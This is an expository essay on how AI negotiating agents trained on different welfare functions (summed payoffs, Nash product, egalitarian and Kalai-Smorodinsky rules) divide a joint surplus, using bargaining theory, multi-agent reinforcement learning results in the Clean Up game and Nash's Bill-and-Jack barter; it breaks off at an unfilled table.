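# Which division of surplus cooperative AI agents should be trained to reach

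## The problem of dividing a joint gain

People and firms cooperate because they can do better together than apart. Economists call what they gain, compared with having no agreement, the surplus. The parties can nearly always cooperate in more than one way, and these ways divide the surplus differently. For example, an employer and a union both lose from a strike, but they want different wages. This is what game theorists call a bargaining problem, in which everyone wants some agreement but they disagree about which one. The mathematical theory of such problems goes back to a paper John Nash published in 1950.

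AI agents now bargain on other people's behalf. An agent here is a software system, usually a large language model with access to tools, that pursues a goal over many steps without constant supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. One agent can have several principals. Anthropic, for example, applies the word to itself, to the businesses that build products on its model Claude, and to the people who use those products. The typical bargaining case is simpler, with one agent for each side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, points out that once a firm authorises an agent to negotiate, the agent's offers and acceptances directly determine the contract terms and the surplus. The agent can create value, give value to the other side, or destroy it by stalling or by accepting a deal that is worse than no deal.

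*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested language models on 160 negotiation tasks between buyers and sellers. The models reached agreement easily, but the deals were rarely good. Claude came close to the largest attainable surplus 21.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.5% of the time. Each model reached a deal that was also reasonably balanced only about 8% of the time, where "balanced" means that, at full efficiency, neither side takes less than about 28% of the surplus. These models date from early 2026, and later ones may capture more of the surplus, but they will still have to decide how to split it.

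### How a training target makes the choice

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts it to collect more reward. If the agent serves one person, the reward can track that person's payoff. For this reason, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) observes, single-agent learning avoids the normative questions that dominate the multi-agent case. With two people there are two payoffs, but a procedure that trains the agents jointly needs one number. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of the field, warns that it may be impossible to define a single reward for all the agents when their rewards differ.

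Developers define a welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's payoffs into one number, and use it to rank outcomes or train agents. An agent that has learned to maximise that number has, in effect, a ranking of possible agreements before it meets any counterpart.

The usual formula is the summed payoff, also known as the utilitarian welfare function or, in papers on learning agents, collective return. It is attractive because it can make cooperation the better choice for each player, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each; if both defect, they get 1 each; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so self-interested players end up with 1 each. If each player is instead rewarded with the sum of both payoffs,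 mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each of them, a lone defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating pays better whatever the other player does. Garrido-Merchán discusses this change and adds that the designer has replaced the original game with a different one and should report it that way.

The prisoner's dilemma cannot show how maximising the sum of payoffs would divide a gain, because its cooperative outcome is already equal. Many standard test games have the same limitation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI behaviour in simple games, considers the sum, the product and the minimum of the payoffs, finds that they largely agree, and reports only the sum. That is reasonable for those games but tells us little about others. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues object that research on learning agents has mostly used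 environments with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept, while many real situations have several. In those situations, the choice of formula can greatly affect who gets what. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), selecting trained agents by the sum of their returns gave almost the same total harvest as selecting them by the product, but the harvest was divided very differently.

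### Two deals

Suppose a supermarket chain and a small bakery negotiate a supply contract through agents. The chain pays all its suppliers a fixed list price, so only the delivery schedule is negotiable. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars a month. If the talks fail, the chain earns 0 from the empty shelf and the bakery earns 10 from its own shop. These payoffs are the disagreement point. A party's gain is its payoff from an agreement minus its payoff at the disagreement point. Deal X, one big delivery a week, gives the chain a gain of 9 and the bakery a gain of 1. Deal Y, a small delivery every morning, gives the chain a gain of 5 and the bakery a gain of 4.

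Either deal leaves both parties better off than no deal. If these are the only deals on offer, both are also Pareto-optimal, meaning no available outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other. The chain loses 4 in a move from X to Y, and the bakery loses 3 in a move back. Pareto-optimality is a weak test, and Murphy notes that it guarantees nothing about the total or its distribution.

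So the choice between X and Y depends on the welfare function. The gains add up to 10 under X and 9 under Y, so an agent trained to maximize the sum will pick X. The Nash product, which multiplies the gains, is higher under Y, at 20 compared with 9. The egalitarian rule compares the smallest gains, and it also ranks Y higher, because the smallest gain is 4 under Y and 1 under X.

A defender of the sum can reasonably reply that the parties should make the total as large as possible and then share it. If the chain could pay the bakery 3.5, X would leave them with 5.5 and 4.5, which is better than Y for both. This works wherever money can move freely between the parties, and it fails here only because the price is fixed. But even where payments are possible, an agent trained on the total alone has no reason to make one, because a payment between the parties leaves the total unchanged.

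Some pairs of deals are less contentious than X and Y. Stastny and colleagues give the example of payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, but no impartial welfare function (one that ignores which party is which) ranks (1, 11) first, because swapping the parties turns it into (11, 1), and both of those payoffs are lower than in (15, 10). Swapping the parties doesn't settle the choice between X and Y, because the better-off party does best under X and the worse-off party does best under Y. Choosing between them requires deciding how to weigh a gain for one against a loss for the other.

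### From the sum to the minimum in one formula

The sum, the product and the minimum look like unrelated ideas, but they belong to one family. Take each party's gain x, compute

x^(1−a) / (1−a), or ln x when a = 1,

and add up the results. The number a is the inequality-aversion parameter. At a = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At a = 1 it is a sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes exactly as the product does. As a grows towards infinity, the ranking comes to depend on the smallest gain alone.

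| a | Deal X (9, 1) | Deal Y (5, 4) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | X |
| 0.25 | 8.26 | 8.23 | X |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.47 | Y |
| 1 | 2.20 | 3.00 | Y |
| 2 | −1.11 | −0.45 | Y |

Scores in different rows cannot be compared, and within a row only their order matters. That order flips when a is about 0.26, where 9^0.74 + 1 equals 5^0.74 + 4^0.74. In this example, then, moving only about a quarter of the way from the sum to the product is enough to make X lose. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen, and would be about 0.66 if X gave the chain 12 instead of 9.

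The parameter a sets how much less a small extra benefit counts when it goes to a party that already gains a lot. For a party with gain x, the benefit counts in proportion to x^(−a). Under deal X, the chain gains 9 and the bakery gains 1, so a small extra benefit to the chain counts as much as the same benefit to the bakery when a is 0, a ninth as much when a is 1, and an eighty-first as much when a is 2.

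*Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) describes this family, in an equivalent form, as the standard way to move between efficiency and fairness, and credits it to the economists Anthony Atkinson and Hervé Moulin. Network engineers call it α-fairness and use it to share out bandwidth. AI developers have begun to train on it. *GTAlign* (2025) rewards a language model with the geometric mean of two scores, one for the user's welfare and one for the model's, because that mean is zero if either score is zero. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of agents at a = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Higher values mostly gave more equal outcomes, but performance fell sharply above 1. This happens because the discounting shrinks the successful agents' weights towards zero, so the training signal comes almost entirely from the worst learner, and if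 that agent gets stuck, the whole group stops improving. A developer who wants to train on something close to the minimum therefore has to solve this engineering problem as well as the moral one.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is a rival to the sum from outside the family. It picks the Pareto-optimal outcome at which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so applying it requires knowing each party's best possible deal as well as the available gains.

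### What the numbers stand for

This arithmetic treats a gain of 1 to the bakery as equal to a gain of 1 to the chain. Whether that is right depends on what the numbers measure. They may be money, which has a common unit, though a thousand dollars that would rescue a bakery would hardly matter to a supermarket chain. In a computer game they are points on a scale the designer chose. In decision theory they represent the strength of a person's preferences, inferred from choices among gambles, and those choices fix neither the zero nor the unit of the scale. Moral philosophers usually use them to mean wellbeing, or how well someone's life goes, which is the quantity most worth comparing and the hardest to measure.

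The choice of unit can change which deal the sum and the minimum favour. Suppose a programmer records the bakery's gains in hundreds of dollars and leaves the chain's in thousands. X becomes (9, 10) and Y becomes (5, 40). The deals themselves are the same, but the sum now favours Y, by 45 to 19, and the minimum now favours X, by 9 to 5. Only the product ranks the deals as before, because 200 to 90 is the same ratio as 20 to 9. Unlike the Nash product, the sum and the egalitarian rule need an interpersonal comparison, a single scale for both people's payoffs. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) makes a related practical point, that a geometric mean reduces the influence of users whose values are much larger than everyone else's.

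The best division can also depend on whether gains are measured in money or in preferences, even when no one has made a mistake. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents who divide a pie. One is risk-neutral and values a share x at x, while the other is risk-averse and values a share y at √y. The shares of pie add up to the same total under every division. The sum of the valuations is highest when the risk-neutral agent gets three quarters of the pie, and their product is highest when that agent gets two thirds.

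If the developer forgets to subtract the disagreement point, the 10 the bakery earns from its own shop stays in the calculation, and the payoffs are (9, 11) under X and (5, 14) under Y. The sum still favours X, because adding the same constant to every outcome doesn't change their order. But the product and the minimum now favour X too, by 99 to 70 and by 9 to 5, so the mistake changes the result as much as switching to a different welfare function would. The literature treats the baseline inconsistently. Murphy multiplies raw returns, while *GT-HarmBench* first subtracts each player's lowest payoff in the game, which may not be what the player would get if talks failed. Garrido-Merchán remarks that designers have to specify the fallback and usually leave it implicit.

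### Where unequal power comes from

Bargaining power is whatever lets a party get more in a negotiation. Its most familiar source is an outside option, something the party can turn to if there is no deal. Negotiators call the best such option a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark for language models, defines it as the walk-away payoff below which no rational party accepts a deal. Suppose two people divide 10 dollars so that both gain equally compared with having no deal. If neither has an alternative, each gets 5. If one of them could earn 4 elsewhere, the surplus is only 6, so each gains 3 and the split is 7 to 3.

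A threat changes the disagreement point by lowering the other person's payoff instead of raising one's own. Suppose that neither person has an alternative, but one can inflict a loss of 4 on the other if talks fail. The disagreement point is then 0 and −4, so the surplus is 14. Each person gains 7, and the division is again 7 to 3. A rule based only on gains over the disagreement point therefore treats a credible threat to break a window the same way as a better job offer.

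Patience is a less visible source of bargaining power. In the standard model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each round of delay multiplies its value by a discount factor δ. Let s be the proposer's share when both parties are equally patient. Whoever rejects an offer becomes the next proposer and gets s one round later, which is worth δs today. The proposer therefore offers δs and keeps 1 − δs, so s = 1/(1+δ). The first proposer gets two thirds of the pie if δ is 0.5, but barely more than half if δ is 0.99. If one party has a δ of 0.99 and the other has a δ of 0.9, the same reasoning gives the more patient party over 90% of the pie, whoever proposes first.

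Muthoo (1999), in *Bargaining theory with applications*, adds the risk that talks break down, the ability to commit to a position, and private information. A buyer who knows the seller's lowest acceptable price, for example, can offer a cent above it. Wealth helps with most of these, since a rich party can more easily wait, walk away and find things out.

A richer party can also afford a better agent. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways parties can differ: whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Quality includes temperament as well as intelligence, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service. The researchers expect parties with weaker agents to get worse deals in some markets, but think cheap, capable agents could also narrow existing gaps by giving consumers a negotiator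 they could never have hired. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the party with the weaker agent predictably loses, but leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing inequalities.

Threats and outside options can change how the Nash product and the egalitarian rule rank outcomes, but not a ranking by summed payoffs, which is the same wherever the disagreement point lies. This is an advantage of the sum, at least for anyone who thinks that threats should earn nothing. However, a party with a strong outside option may refuse the deal that the sum recommends.

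### Three separate questions

People often argue about training targets without distinguishing which outcome is best, which the parties would agree to, and which target a developer should train on.

Which outcome is best is a moral question. One person may favour X because it produces more in total, and another may favour Y because X leaves the bakery with so little. Neither judgement depends on who is the tougher negotiator. It is a separate question, about behaviour, which outcome the parties would agree to. The bakery may think Y much fairer and still sign X, because 1 is more than nothing and the chain can wait. People propose the division that maximises the Nash product as a fair compromise. Rubinstein's model also predicts that division when both parties are equally and almost perfectly patient, but this doesn't make it fair.

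The choice of a training target draws on both answers and on the developer's position. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the perspective of a planner, who wants the group as a whole to do well, from that of an individual, who wants to do well within it. A company that trains the agents on every side of a market is something like a planner, but one that sells an agent only to the supermarket may lose that customer if the supermarket learns that its agent gives weight to the bakery's gains. Baumann proposes only that learning algorithms should reach some Pareto-optimal outcome. Requiring them to reach the one with the highest welfare may be too demanding when the parties have different ideas of fairness.

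Stastny and colleagues imagine companies that train their negotiating agents separately, each on a welfare function its developer considers reasonable. If the supermarket's agent insists on X because the total is larger, and the bakery's agent insists on Y because the gains are more equal, both parties can end up at the disagreement point.

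## The Clean Up game: agents trained on the summed reward

Researchers have tested several welfare functions on learning agents, mostly in small computer games. They often use Clean Up, a game in which several agents move around a grid with an orchard and a river. Agents earn points only by eating apples, at 1 point per apple. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and at a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Any agent can clean the river, but it can't pick apples while it cleans. Each agent therefore does best if the others do the cleaning.

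If nobody cleans, the apples soon run out and everyone gets almost nothing. That is in effect the disagreement point, so an agent's gain is roughly the number of apples it eats. The agents can divide the harvest in many ways. They can all do some cleaning and some eating, they can take turns, or some can clean permanently while the others eat.

In Commons Harvest, a companion game without a river, apples grow back only near remaining apples, so an agent that eats the last ones in a patch destroys it for everyone. Agents cooperate by holding back from eating, whereas in Clean Up they cooperate by doing work. In many versions of both games, agents can fire a beam that moves another agent elsewhere, removes it for a while or takes points from it.

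### How the sum became both target and yardstick

In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the two moves is labelled "cooperate", but in a game with thousands of small movements, no single movement can be labelled that way. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich (2017) therefore trained agents to maximise the two players' total payoff and treated the resulting behaviour as cooperation. In the same year, Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced the term "sequential social dilemmas" for games in which cooperation is a way of behaving over many steps.

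*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) lists four measures for scoring such games, which date from 2017: efficiency, equality, sustainability (whether the rewards keep coming) and peace (how little the agents attack each other). Efficiency is the summed reward per step. Melting Pot, a collection of test games that DeepMind released in 2021, scores the agents under test by their average reward, which for a group of fixed size gives the same ranking as the total. A researcher could now use the total both to train agents and to grade them, and neither number would show whether the reward was divided unevenly.

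Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018), who introduced Clean Up, instead left each agent with its own reward but subtracted two penalties for inequality, an idea from a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. One penalty grows with how far other agents are ahead, and the other with how far the agent itself is ahead. The comparison uses running totals in which older rewards count for less, because the reward on any single step is weak evidence of who is doing well. According to *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, aversion to being ahead leads an agent to do its share of the cleaning, whereas aversion to being behind gives it a reason to fire at agents that take more.

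Researchers call these agents inequity-averse. The penalties are part of an individual agent's reward, unlike the inequality-aversion parameter, which is part of a welfare function for the whole group.

### Why the sum is convenient

Developers have good practical reasons to use the sum. If every agent receives the group's total as its reward, all of them pursue the same goal, and a conflict of interest becomes a coordination problem. The total is also easy to compute during the game. An agent's score for an episode is the sum of its points at each step, so the trainer can add up everybody's points at each step and give every agent that total. Xu and colleagues point out that, because expectations are linear, a group's expected total is the sum of its members' expected totals. Algorithms for a single shared reward therefore work without any change.

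Logarithms don't add up like this. The logarithm of 8 is 2.08, but the logarithms of 3 and 5 add up to 2.71. A trainer who took the logarithm of each step's reward would encourage a steady supply of apples over time rather than an even division among agents. The trainer instead has to estimate each agent's expected total for the whole episode and take the logarithm of that. Xu and colleagues attach a record of the episode's starting state to every later step for this purpose. To ensure that the logarithm always exists, they also rule out negative rewards and add 0.1 to each agent's expected total. A version of Commons Harvest in which a hit from the beam takes away 50 points wouldn't meet their conditions.

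### Forty apples or 120

The same group had published *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) a few months earlier, in February, which directly compares the sum and the product. They trained seven agents to play Clean Up on either the summed reward or the sum of logarithms, which is equivalent to the Nash product.

In this set-up, each agent counts its own payoff in full and everyone else's at a fraction w, called the altruism level. At w = 0 the agents are selfish, and at w = 1 they all have the same objective. The altruism level is different from the inequality-aversion parameter.

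They first worked out how much altruism a one-shot dilemma requires. Suppose mutual cooperation pays R, a lone defector gets T, and the cooperator whom the defector exploits gets S. With logarithms, and with T greater than R, cooperating is a best reply to cooperation if

w ≥ (ln T − ln R) / (ln R − ln S).

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, R is 3, T is 5 and S is 0. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so we add 1 to every payoff, which makes R 4, T 6 and S 1. The required altruism level, w, is then about 0.29. If players add up plain payoffs instead of logarithms, cooperating is worth 4 + 4w and defecting 6 + w, so w must be at least 0.67. The logarithm always lowers the requirement in games like this, because it makes the victim's loss count for more relative to the defector's gain.

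Xu and colleagues then turned to agents that learn over many steps. The usual method adjusts each agent so that it repeats actions with a high advantage, meaning actions that turned out better than expected. When the agents share the summed reward, the advantage of an action is the total over all agents:

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

With logarithms, the trainer divides each agent's advantage by V, the total that this agent can expect over the episode:

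A₁/V₁ + A₂/V₂ + … + Aₙ/Vₙ

Each term is divided by V because the slope of ln V is 1/V. If the altruism level is below 1, the other agents' terms are also multiplied by w. Suppose one agent expects to eat 40 apples and another expects to eat 2. An action that gains the first agent one apple and loses the second half an apple scores +0.5 under the sum, so training makes it more likely. With logarithms, the same action scores 1/40 − 0.5/2, or about −0.23, so training makes it less likely.

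Each agent had its own neural networks and saw only an 11-by-11 window around itself. The researchers kept episodes short, at 100 steps, so that an agent that happened to start near the orchard would have an advantage over one that started near the river. They compared the two objectives at an altruism level of 1.

The agents trained on the summed reward levelled off at about 40 apples per episode. The agents trained on the sum of logarithms reached about 120, and all seven ate similar amounts. In the summed-reward group, only two agents learned to harvest, while the other five cleaned or did nothing useful. That group's Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was near 0.8. The maximum with seven agents is 0.86, when one agent eats everything.

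The summed reward looks even worse when we count apples per eater. In the unequal group, two agents shared 40 apples, an average of 20 each, while the seven agents in the equal group shared 120, about 17 each. Those two were barely better off than an ordinary member of the equal group, and the other five agents in their group had practically nothing.

Xu and colleagues blame the shared reward for rewarding agents for results they did not cause. If one agent wanders along the riverbank while another eats an apple, both receive a point, so training reinforces the wandering as well as the eating. Dividing by V reduces this problem. An agent that rarely eats has a small V, so its own first apples count heavily in the update, while an apple eaten by an experienced harvester counts for little.

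The results at other altruism levels fit this explanation. Among agents trained on logarithms with the same algorithm, the group at 0.7 gathered the most apples, while the group at 1 gathered the fewest and shared them least evenly, as measured by the Gini index. A somewhat selfish agent's reward depends more on its own actions, which makes it easier to learn from. The harvest was smaller at 0.2 than at 0.7, apparently because the agents no longer coordinated enough to keep the river clean. Only the group at 1 was trained on exactly the product, and it did worst, so even a developer who wants the highest product might do better to train on something else.

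### A failure of learning

The gap between 40 and 120 apples shows that agents trained to maximise the total didn't maximise it. It isn't a moral objection to the sum, because anyone who judges outcomes by the total must agree that 120 is better than 40. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish a standard for judging outcomes from a procedure for reaching them. A utilitarian who read the February results could switch to training on logarithms without giving up utilitarianism.

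If the problem lay in the learning, a better algorithm should shrink the gap, and it did in the June 2026 follow-up. Xu and colleagues compared their new fair methods with two stronger algorithms for training agents on the summed reward. These algorithms update the agents one at a time, and each update takes account of the changes already made to the others. In Clean Up, the fair methods gathered hardly any more apples than these algorithms, although higher inequality aversion still tended to give a more equal division. In Commons Harvest, the fair methods achieved a slightly higher total and divided it more equally.

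The follow-up also changed conditions other than the algorithm, such as making episodes five times as long, so the better algorithm may not account for all of the improvement. But because the threefold advantage nearly disappeared under the new conditions, it was probably never a stable property of the two objectives. The February paper lists stronger algorithms for maximizing the sum as a next step, and notes that seven agents put too little pressure on the apple supply to create real scarcity.

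The fair algorithms' trouble with strong inequality aversion was also a failure of learning. With the inequality-aversion parameter at 1.5, one of the two algorithms had large drops in its Clean Up harvest during training. For the other, the researchers limited each update to a tenth of the change they allowed at 0.5 or 1.

Training a language model on the product of the two parties' scores gives similar evidence outside the Clean Up game. *GTAlign* gave a small, 3-billion-parameter model four kinds of task: mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. It compared the version trained on the geometric mean of the user's and the model's scores with versions trained on an equally weighted sum of the scores, on the user's score alone, and on the model's score alone.

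The version trained on the geometric mean scored higher on it, as expected, but it also scored higher on the plain sum. The table shows the sum of the average user score and the average model score for three of the versions.

| Version trained on | Mathematics | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Harmful and harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both scores | 0.918 | 1.177 | 1.416 | 1.424 |
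| Geometric mean | 1.028 | 1.218 | 1.472 | 1.446 |
| Model's score alone | 0.945 | 1.100 | 1.438 | 1.302 |

The bottom row shows that, in mathematics and on ambiguous questions, a version trained with no regard for the user's score reached a higher sum than the version trained on the sum. That shouldn't have happened if training on the sum had worked properly. The product may be a better training signal here because it gives the most weight to raising whichever score is lower.

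The researchers also asked three people to rate answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The version trained on the geometric mean averaged 4.15, against 3.73 for a version trained only on example answers. The raters didn't score the version trained on the sum, so the ratings don't show which of the two targets people prefer.

### A high total with nothing for the poorest

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, from October 2026, describes agents that achieve a high total reward but divide it badly, which is the kind of case the moral objection to the sum requires. Its version of Clean Up has five agents and 1,000-step episodes, and training lasted 5 million steps, compared with 300,000 in the February study.

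The most productive group consisted of benevolent agents, which each received their own reward plus a weighted average of the others' recent rewards. This isn't exactly the summed reward, because the researchers tuned the weight, but like the sum, it ignores how evenly rewards are distributed. The group ate about 1,530 apples per episode. Its richest agent ate a third of them and cleaned almost nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing throughout training.

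Another group consisted of inequity-averse agents that couldn't see each other's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then used that prediction to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw happen to them. These agents produced roughly 1,350 apples, about 180 (12%) fewer than the agents trained on the summed reward. Each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, so the poorest agent got around 270 apples instead of none.

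The benevolent group has the higher sum, but the equal group has the higher product and the higher minimum. The researchers report a version of Nash welfare, a geometric mean with 1 added to each agent's harvest so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. The benevolent group scored 70 on this measure and the equal group scored 270.

The researchers tried more than a hundred settings with five agents before choosing which to report, and the results show when the conflict arises. Up to about 1,000 apples, settings that produced more also tended to have higher Nash welfare, because if the agents produced no apples, nobody ate. Above that level, Nash welfare kept rising with the harvest in some settings, while in others the harvest rose even further but some agents were left with little. So the choice between sum and product may not matter much for agents that have barely learned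 to cooperate, and it matters more as they improve.

The rules of Clean Up allow principals to receive equal shares without reducing the total harvest. The group with more equal shares harvested 12% less, but it also used a different learning method. All five agents have the same abilities, so a developer could take the benevolent group and draw lots before each episode to decide which agent works for which principal. The total would stay at 1,530 apples, and over many episodes every principal would average about 306 per episode. The summed reward is the same with or without this lottery, so it gives no reason to adopt it, just as it gave the supermarket's agent no reason to compensate the bakery.

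A simpler game from the same study, called Escape Room, shows how hard it can be for agents to find such an arrangement by themselves. Five agents are in a room with a door that opens only if at least three of them pull a lever at the same time. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever and gains 10 for leaving through the open door. The best possible total is 17, with three agents pulling and two leaving. The agents could keep that total and average 3.4 points each per episode if they took turns. But every group that learned to escape left the same agents at the lever in every episode. The researchers then had the agents keep a record across episodes and discounted the gains of any agent that had been ahead. This spread the losses among the agents, but the total fell to about a quarter of the maximum because the agents had no signal in the game for whose turn it was.

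Inequity aversion has problems too. In the tuning runs, agents that could see each other's true rewards harvested nothing when the penalty for being ahead was strong. An agent that has just eaten an apple appears to be far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner as well, so the agents stopped eating. When everyone has zero, the group is perfectly equal and a penalty on differences does not apply, whereas the product is at its lowest possible value.

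The successful inequity-averse group avoided this trap because its agents also estimated the others' future rewards. But when the researchers restricted each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window, those estimates became misleading and cooperation collapsed. The benevolent agents that relied on their own estimates of others' rewards coped much better with this restriction.

### Agents with unequal abilities

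The agents described so far had equal abilities, and some did better than others only because of starting positions and chance during training. Demir and colleagues built versions of these games in which the agents differ from the start. In their Commons Harvest, five of the ten agents earn 1.5 points per apple and the other five earn 0.5.

Ordinary inequity aversion failed badly here because the low-reward agents fell behind even when they behaved exactly like the others, and the penalty for being behind was so heavy that they stopped moving. The high-reward agents ate all the remaining apples. The researchers also tried social value orientation, which rewards an agent for keeping its rewards in a set ratio to the others' average, here an equal one. The low-reward agents then appeared to target the high-reward agents with their beams, since temporarily removing a high-reward agent from the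 game can narrow the gap.

Demir and colleagues respond by rescaling each agent's recent rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 is the least that agent has received so far in the episode and 1 is the most. They compare agents only on this scale, so an agent no longer counts as better off merely because its apples are worth more. With this and two other changes, both types of agent cooperated, total rewards rose and the targeted attacks stopped.

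The idea resembles the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, with its equal fractions, and shares a questionable feature. In one of the researchers' examples, a prisoner's dilemma, a prior conviction adds five years to one prisoner's sentence whatever happens. After rescaling, the two prisoners look equally well off whenever they both cooperate, although one will spend five more years in prison. Rescaling is sensible for detecting who is cooperating, but as a measure of who is worse off, it leaves out the disadvantage that an egalitarian would care about most.

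Another of their changes gives each agent its own weight on the social penalties, so that agents with more influence on the environment face a stricter standard. They tested this in a Commons Harvest where half the agents had a wider beam. Ordinary inequity aversion increased the difference between the agents with the wider beam and the rest, and the modified version removed it. The developer has to decide by hand which agents count as powerful and how much stricter their standard should be, which is easy in a game with two types of agent but would be contentious in a market.

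Suppose that a high-reward agent, which gets 1.5 points per apple, and a low-reward agent, which gets 0.5, have 100 apples to divide, and no more will grow. Maximizing the sum gives all 100 apples to the high-reward agent, for a total of 150 points, and none to the other. The Nash product is highest when each gets 50 apples, which gives them 75 and 25 points. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same split, since each agent then has half of the most points it could have had. The egalitarian rule gives 75 apples to the low-reward agent, so that both end up with 37.5 points.

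Trained agents don't necessarily follow any of these rules. In one experiment, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* doubled the value of an apple for two of the five Clean Up agents. Under every training method, those two ate about as many apples as the others and so got about twice the reward. Maximizing the product would divide a fixed stock of apples in roughly the same way, but none of the methods was designed to produce that division.

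### Whose apples they are

Whether any of these divisions is unfair depends on who the rewards belong to. The agents in Clean Up are small neural networks that act for no one, and few people think they mind cleaning. If a fruit company owned all five, it would rightly prefer the group that produces 1,530 apples and wouldn't care which agent picks them. A permanent division of labour would then be no more unjust than using one machine to wash fruit and another to pack it.

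The model's "welfare" in *GTAlign* raises the same question. Answer quality makes up 40% of it, answer length determines another 20%, and the remaining 40% measures whether the model followed a required format and reasoned correctly about a table of payoffs. Nobody is worse off in any serious sense when the format score is low, so a formula that balances this score against the user's interests is a training device rather than a fair compromise between two parties.

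Answer length is different because someone pays for it. Under a flat subscription, the company that runs the model saves money on short answers, and users don't care about the cost. When users pay by the word, they prefer short answers and the company earns more from long ones. The company and its users are therefore real parties with opposed interests. The researchers built a way to adjust the payoffs in the middle of the model's reasoning when the pricing changes. The company controls the payoff formula, and the researchers acknowledge that a provider could misuse this method.

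Suppose that the five agents in Clean Up belong to five households, each of which eats what its agent picks. Under the benevolent training, two households do almost all the work, and one of them gets no apples. Here an unequal division needs a justification, and a larger total for the group is only a partial one. The household with no apples would lose nothing by withdrawing its agent, and if both cleaners left, the river would fill with waste and the other three households would soon run out of apples. The agents in the game can't threaten to leave, because the trainer decides who plays, but people who have a choice can ask for better terms before they agree to clean.

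## Nash's barter between Bill and Jack: four rules, four divisions

People who can refuse to take part in a joint project have some say in its terms, and bargaining theory is an attempt to work out how much. The main example in Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money and can only swap their belongings. Nash assigns each item a value for Bill and a value for Jack.

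| Item | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Bill and Jack each value a bundle at the sum of what its items are worth to them. If they don't trade, each keeps what he has. This is the disagreement point, and the numbers below are gains over it. For example, if Bill swaps his book for Jack's pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. Nash assumes that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, which are strong assumptions to make about real negotiators.

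Nash also lets them agree on lotteries, such as a coin toss for the knife. Bill's half chance of getting it counts as 3, half the knife's value to him, because the values represent each person's choices among gambles.

There are 512 ways to distribute nine items between two people, but most of them are wasteful. We can find the others by first giving Bill everything, then handing items to Jack, beginning with those that bring Jack the most for each unit Bill loses. When Bill has everything, Bill gains 22 and Jack loses 6. The book goes to Jack first, because Jack gains 4 from it and Bill loses only 2, which brings the gains to (20, −2), with Bill's written first. The whip, the bat and the hat are each worth the same to both, and handing over all three leads to (14, 4). The ball leads to (12, 5), the knife to (6, 7), and the toy and the box together to (−2, 9). Lotteries between neighbouring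 deals give the outcomes on the straight lines between these points. All the Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on those lines and their extensions at either end, where one person takes nearly everything.

### What each rule picks

The sum of the gains is largest when each item goes to whoever values it more. Bill gets the pen, the toy and the knife, keeps the ball and the box, and gives up the book. Bill and Jack value the whip, the bat and the hat equally, so the total gain is 18 whoever gets them. If Jack has all three, Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4. If Bill has all three, Bill gains 20 and Jack loses 2, so Jack would have done better not to trade. An agent trained to maximise the sum would be rewarded equally for either deal.

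The Nash product is highest at (12, 5), where Bill gives Jack the book, the whip, the ball and the bat for the pen, the toy and the knife. The product there is 60, compared with 56 at (14, 4) and 42 at (6, 7), and no lottery over trades gives a higher one.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is based on the most that each person could gain. *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015) explains that these maximums exclude deals that leave someone worse off than no deal, because that person would never agree to them. Bill could therefore gain at most 18, and Jack at most 8.5. The rule gives each about 62% of his maximum, or roughly 11.2 for Bill and 5.3 for Jack. They can achieve this by making Nash's trade with one change, a lottery that gives Jack a 14% chance of keeping the knife.

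The egalitarian rule raises Jack's chance of keeping the knife to seven eighths, and each of them then gains 6.75.

| Rule | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
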